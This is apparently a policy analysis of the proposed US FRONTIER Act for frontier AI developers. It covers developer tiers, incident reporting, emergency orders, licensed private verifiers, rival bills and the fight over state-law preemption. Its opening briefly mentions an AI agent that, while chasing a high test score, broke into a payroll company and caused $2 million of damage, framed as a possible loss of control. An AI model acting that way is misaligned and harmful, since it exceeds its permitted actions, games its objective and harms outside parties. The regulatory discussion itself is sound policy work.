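The FRONTIER Act would probably require the developer to report the payroll break-in to the federal government. The bill counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model, or theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report the incident to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so the developer could argue that an agent trying to get a high test score was still following instructions. But it could no longer avoid reporting just because the damage was only $2 million.

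### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the bill with Lori Trahan. They began with a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June 2026. It would have made frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft also included $300 million for CAISI over three years, or nearly seven times its current budget.

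The draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. Both this ban and the main federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued for fixing the draft because he thought it contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that the ban made it worse than no law at all. Ted Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI, all Democrats, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

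Obernolte and Trahan then broke up the draft, which might have had to go through eight committees as a single bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. It narrowed the ban on state laws but removed the ban's expiry date. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws.

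### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer's duties increase with its revenue and its spending on AI development, both totaled over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies.

| | Any frontier developer | Large developer | Very large developer |
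|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added at this level | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |
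| When the main added duty starts | When the reporting channel opens, due within 180 days of enactment | One year after enactment | One year after the first available verifier gets a licence |

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the state laws don't do. A company might then no longer be able to satisfy the law with a vague framework. The effect would depend on the requirements the Under Secretary set, because the bill lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't specify, for example, how well a company must protect its weights.

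Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. The maximum daily fine for a single violation would be only about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. Smaller frontier developers could also be fined.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing and money but not lower them. This makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary companies will cross 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. But if dangerous models came to need less computing, only Congress could lower the computing threshold to cover them.

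### A developer with $3 billion in revenue

A hypothetical company took in $500 million, $1 billion and $1.5 billion in the last three years, or $3 billion altogether, and spent $12 billion on developing AI over the same period. It spent enough to count as a very large developer, but its revenue is $2 billion too low, so it counts only as a large developer.

The company would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it had. But it wouldn't need a licensed verifier, so no outsider would have to judge whether the framework was any good. The Under Secretary wouldn't get an assessment of the company's safeguards every six months and couldn't order an extra one after an accident. No verifier would have to warn the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

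If the company took in $3 billion the following year, its 36-month total would rise to $5.5 billion. It would then lose its exemption and, assuming the general deadline had passed, have 90 days to hire a verifier. A company that spent heavily on research but sold little could stay exempt indefinitely.

Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, defended the tiers by arguing that tying coverage to large investments in AI would spare smaller innovators needless red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That is a good argument for a spending test, but it doesn't explain the revenue test. A company that has spent $12 billion on AI is not a small innovator, and low sales don't make its models safer.

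The start-up with no revenue and a model that designs viruses wouldn't count as large. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework or an auditor, or have to report on internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could order it to stop using the model, but only if he learned that the model existed.

The definition of an affiliate might create another gap. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a developer might argue that the revenue of a company that owns it directly doesn't count. This is probably a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

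### How the emergency power would work

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two stages, and a developer could usually go to court only after the second.

In the first stage, the Secretary would issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Unless the danger was too urgent, he would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would take effect as soon as it was served. If it was served on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and if the request came on that last day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to decide. He could choose the hearing officer, but he would have to show the developer the information he had relied on and prove that adequate evidence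 supported the order. The provisional order would end by 15 April unless he issued a final one.

A final order would require a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. The Secretary would have to apply any methods he had published for assessing such risks. The order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only with a new finding based on the latest facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger had passed.

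After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to expedite the case, and the order would normally stay in force in the meantime. The judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or arbitrary. A company that disobeyed the order could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed it could go to prison for up to ten years.

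This procedure is much fairer than the letter that shut down Fable 5, which had no end date and no published test for lifting it. But a provisional order can last up to 45 days, and Fable 5 was off the market for 19. If the government had used this procedure in June, the shutdown could have ended before a judge could hear any challenge except a constitutional one. The bill also requires publication only of final orders. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the public might again have to rely on a leak to read it.

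The power is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and it uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as the state laws, 50 casualties or $1 billion. Under a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the disaster could be years away. A cautious Secretary might find that several models on sale today meet this definition. A court might require a more urgent threat, but the government could reasonably argue from the text for the broader reading.

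### What would become of letters like June's

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure. An order that bypassed the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. This limit would apply whenever such a risk was a substantial part of the grounds for an order, so an official could not avoid it by adding a minor second reason.

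It is less clear whether the clause would have stopped the June directive. The Commerce Department based the directive on export rules, although David Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon. If the department feared a catastrophe, it would have had to follow the new procedure. If it had cited a smaller danger, such as attacks causing $200 million in damage, the exclusivity clause wouldn't have applied and it could still have sent a letter.

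The bill could therefore make it easier to restrict a model for a weak reason than for a strong one. An official who couldn't prove an imminent catastrophe might prefer an export letter because it requires less evidence. Congress could extend the clause to every restriction based on a model's dangerous abilities, but the government might then have no power to act against a model likely to kill 40 people. It might be better to let the government act against smaller dangers under the same rules on evidence and hearings.

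The clause also wouldn't have prevented the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which had little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

The bill's independent verification organisations (IVOs) come from the theory of regulatory markets, which Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their proposal, the government decides what result it wants, such as a very low risk of a certain kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way of achieving it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators, and the government checks the regulators' work and can take away their licences. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that the bill's verifiers would check.

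The theory addresses a real difficulty, since CAISI can't pay what AI companies pay and any detailed rule it wrote might be out of date within a year. A private verifier could offer higher salaries and change its tests whenever the models changed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that such organisations are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. Officials would still need to understand the technology, but they could concentrate on judging a few verifiers instead of every new model.

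Under the bill, an applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test safeguards. Once licensed, it would get access to a developer's unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. METR and Transluce have had to negotiate much weaker terms.

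But the bill itself doesn't require a developer to do what its verifier recommends. The developer would have 14 days to describe its plans, and the verifier would then give an opinion on them. The Under Secretary could write rules requiring some corrections. Without such rules, a developer could release a model that its verifier had called inadequate, unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order.

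The risk of capture is serious because each developer would choose its own verifier. If five companies counted as very large and three verifiers had licences, a verifier that lost one client would lose a fifth of the market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments and could take their business elsewhere if they didn't like the grade. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed.

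As its main safeguard, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unacceptably dangerous. A verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which gives it a good reason to record problems in writing. But if only two or three verifiers existed, the Under Secretary might hesitate to close one. She could reduce the pressure on verifiers by assigning them to companies and paying them from a common fund, although Congress would probably have to change the bill first.

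*What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, praising verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the bill would protect a licensed verifier from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be protected. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would risk losing only its licence.

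Assessing frontier AI companies wouldn't require an enormous number of people. METR's autumn investigation of one question at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. If a full assessment took ten times as much work, assessing five companies twice a year would take about 2,800 person-weeks a year, or around 60 people. It would be hard to find 60 people who understood frontier models, didn't depend on the industry and didn't want to work for it.

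If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, expects the verifier market to take years to develop. The bill seems written with this risk in mind, because it would require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many verifiers existed and how independent they were.

### When benefits have to outweigh catastrophe

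A verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions were "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion but had a 1% chance of helping someone kill a million people. If a life is valued at $10 million, a little less than American agencies usually assume, the expected loss is $100 billion (0.01 × 1,000,000 × $10 million), so the model would pass. If the chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $300 billion and the model would fail.

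No current test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance. The developer would know more than anyone else about the expected benefits and would have an incentive to exaggerate them. Two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Even with perfect information, the standard would permit some avoidable dangers. If a $1 billion safeguard could cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, but the standard wouldn't require the developer to buy it because the model passes without it. The standard also allows more danger from a more useful model, and the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. Aviation regulators instead set a maximum probability for failures that would destroy an aircraft, regardless of how useful the aircraft is.

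There is a case for considering benefits, because a rule that ignored them might ban every frontier model. A tiny risk shouldn't keep doctors from using a model that helps them cure cancer. Congress could keep the comparison of risks and benefits but also require any safeguard whose expected value clearly exceeded its cost. A verifier could often tell that a cheap safeguard was worth having without knowing the exact chance of a catastrophe.

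### Rival proposals

Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, fines and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. Many of these ideas are also in the FRONTIER Act, but the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stricter rules. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The three members were still asking for advice on the text, so it was not yet clear which companies it would cover or how the emergency authority would work.

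A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would rely on the government instead of private verifiers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit the most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. A developer that refused could be fined at least $1 million a day. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already employs people who can work with secret information about dangerous technology.

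The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory but wouldn't set a pass mark. Under the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the testing programme is meant to give Congress the evidence it needs for later regulation. The Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences for developers. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the bill because it takes the danger of superintelligence seriously and even lists nationalisation among the possible responses. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

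A March 2026 discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would instead give AI developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. Such a duty can adapt to new dangers without new legislation, because a court asks what a careful company would have done. But courts usually get involved only after somebody has been hurt, and a duty to users might not help the payroll company, which never used the model that attacked it.

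OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June. It calls for evaluations of severe risks, comparable public reports, third-party audits and a link between safety requirements and government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on testing methods that don't exist yet. A government buyer can't reject an unsafe model until somebody has decided how to measure safety. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, but less to its incident reports, because a company can report stolen weights without an advanced test.

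### The argument over state law

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws. States could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate people and businesses that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy.

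The lawmakers who wrote the bill and several co-sponsors argue that developers need one national standard. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warning that America could fall behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the tech trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, which may stop offering their services in some states.

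CCIA estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most state AI laws in place. The three laws the bill targets hardly affect small businesses and are already similar.

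Opponents include the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, which objects to any limit on state authority over how companies develop AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban in the earlier draft. They feared that companies would use the ban in court to attack other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The signers included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

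Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should handle matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The July text would divide the work roughly this way, but it would also block the main parts of Fiefia's own bill. His position makes most sense if he means that states should act until Congress does.

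Timing is the biggest weakness of the July text. If it had become law on 1 February 2027, the ban on state rules would have started that day. The federal channel for incident reports wouldn't have been due until 31 July, and the first federal frameworks and audits not until February 2028. California might have lost the power to require incident reports up to six months before the federal government started collecting them. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Congress could easily add this to the bill, with no apparent loss to the public.

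ARI worries that courts might apply the ban too broadly, for example to state laws about AI that gives patients bad advice. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the consumer group Public Knowledge was satisfied that the July version left such matters to the states and now supports the bill. The phrase "new substantive obligations" could also cause trouble, because California might argue that SB 53 isn't new.

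Trahan's November revision would keep any state law that protects people better than the federal one. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without a ban on state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is plainly weaker than a 72-hour deadline. But a state law might require reports within 24 hours and cover fewer incidents, and a court would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

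### Whether to license developers, or wait

The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to register and pay a fee, but it would not give the Under Secretary the power to refuse a registration because a model is dangerous. Licensing developers would go further than the Act does, and none of these disputes is about licensing.

Supporters of licences argue that a developer should have to prove its model is safe before using it, because a catastrophe can't be undone. MIRI, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, is sympathetic to that approach. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers to avoid "micromanaging model development" and thinks audits and disclosure can adapt faster. The Trump administration has ruled out compulsory licences under its June order. Like the verifiers, a licensing office would have to judge safety without reliable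 tests. Large companies could pay for a long application more easily than small ones.

Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a statute soon and called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Those who share his view can cite the attack on Hugging Face, which happened less than two weeks before the bill was introduced. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft, arguing in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* that it would have replaced state protections with federal testing systems that didn't yet exist.

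Congress could address both concerns by first requiring things companies can already do, such as reporting incidents, keeping logs and telling the government which models they use internally. It could wait to override state laws until verifiers had shown they could do their job. Companies might object to following two sets of rules for several years, but the state rules are fairly light.

### After the midterm elections

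In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. By early December, this looked very optimistic. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him because he hadn't agreed to her changes. She wanted to protect stricter state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She had released a summary on 19 November but not the full text.

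The annual defence bill remained more likely to include chip export controls than safety duties. Lau and colleagues describe one proposal that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. She would have more allies, since Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

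Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers, which would take the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The July bill offered the industry relief from state safety laws in return for federal duties, while Trahan's new version offers much less. The new version may be a better safety law, but Republicans and the companies have less reason to accept it.
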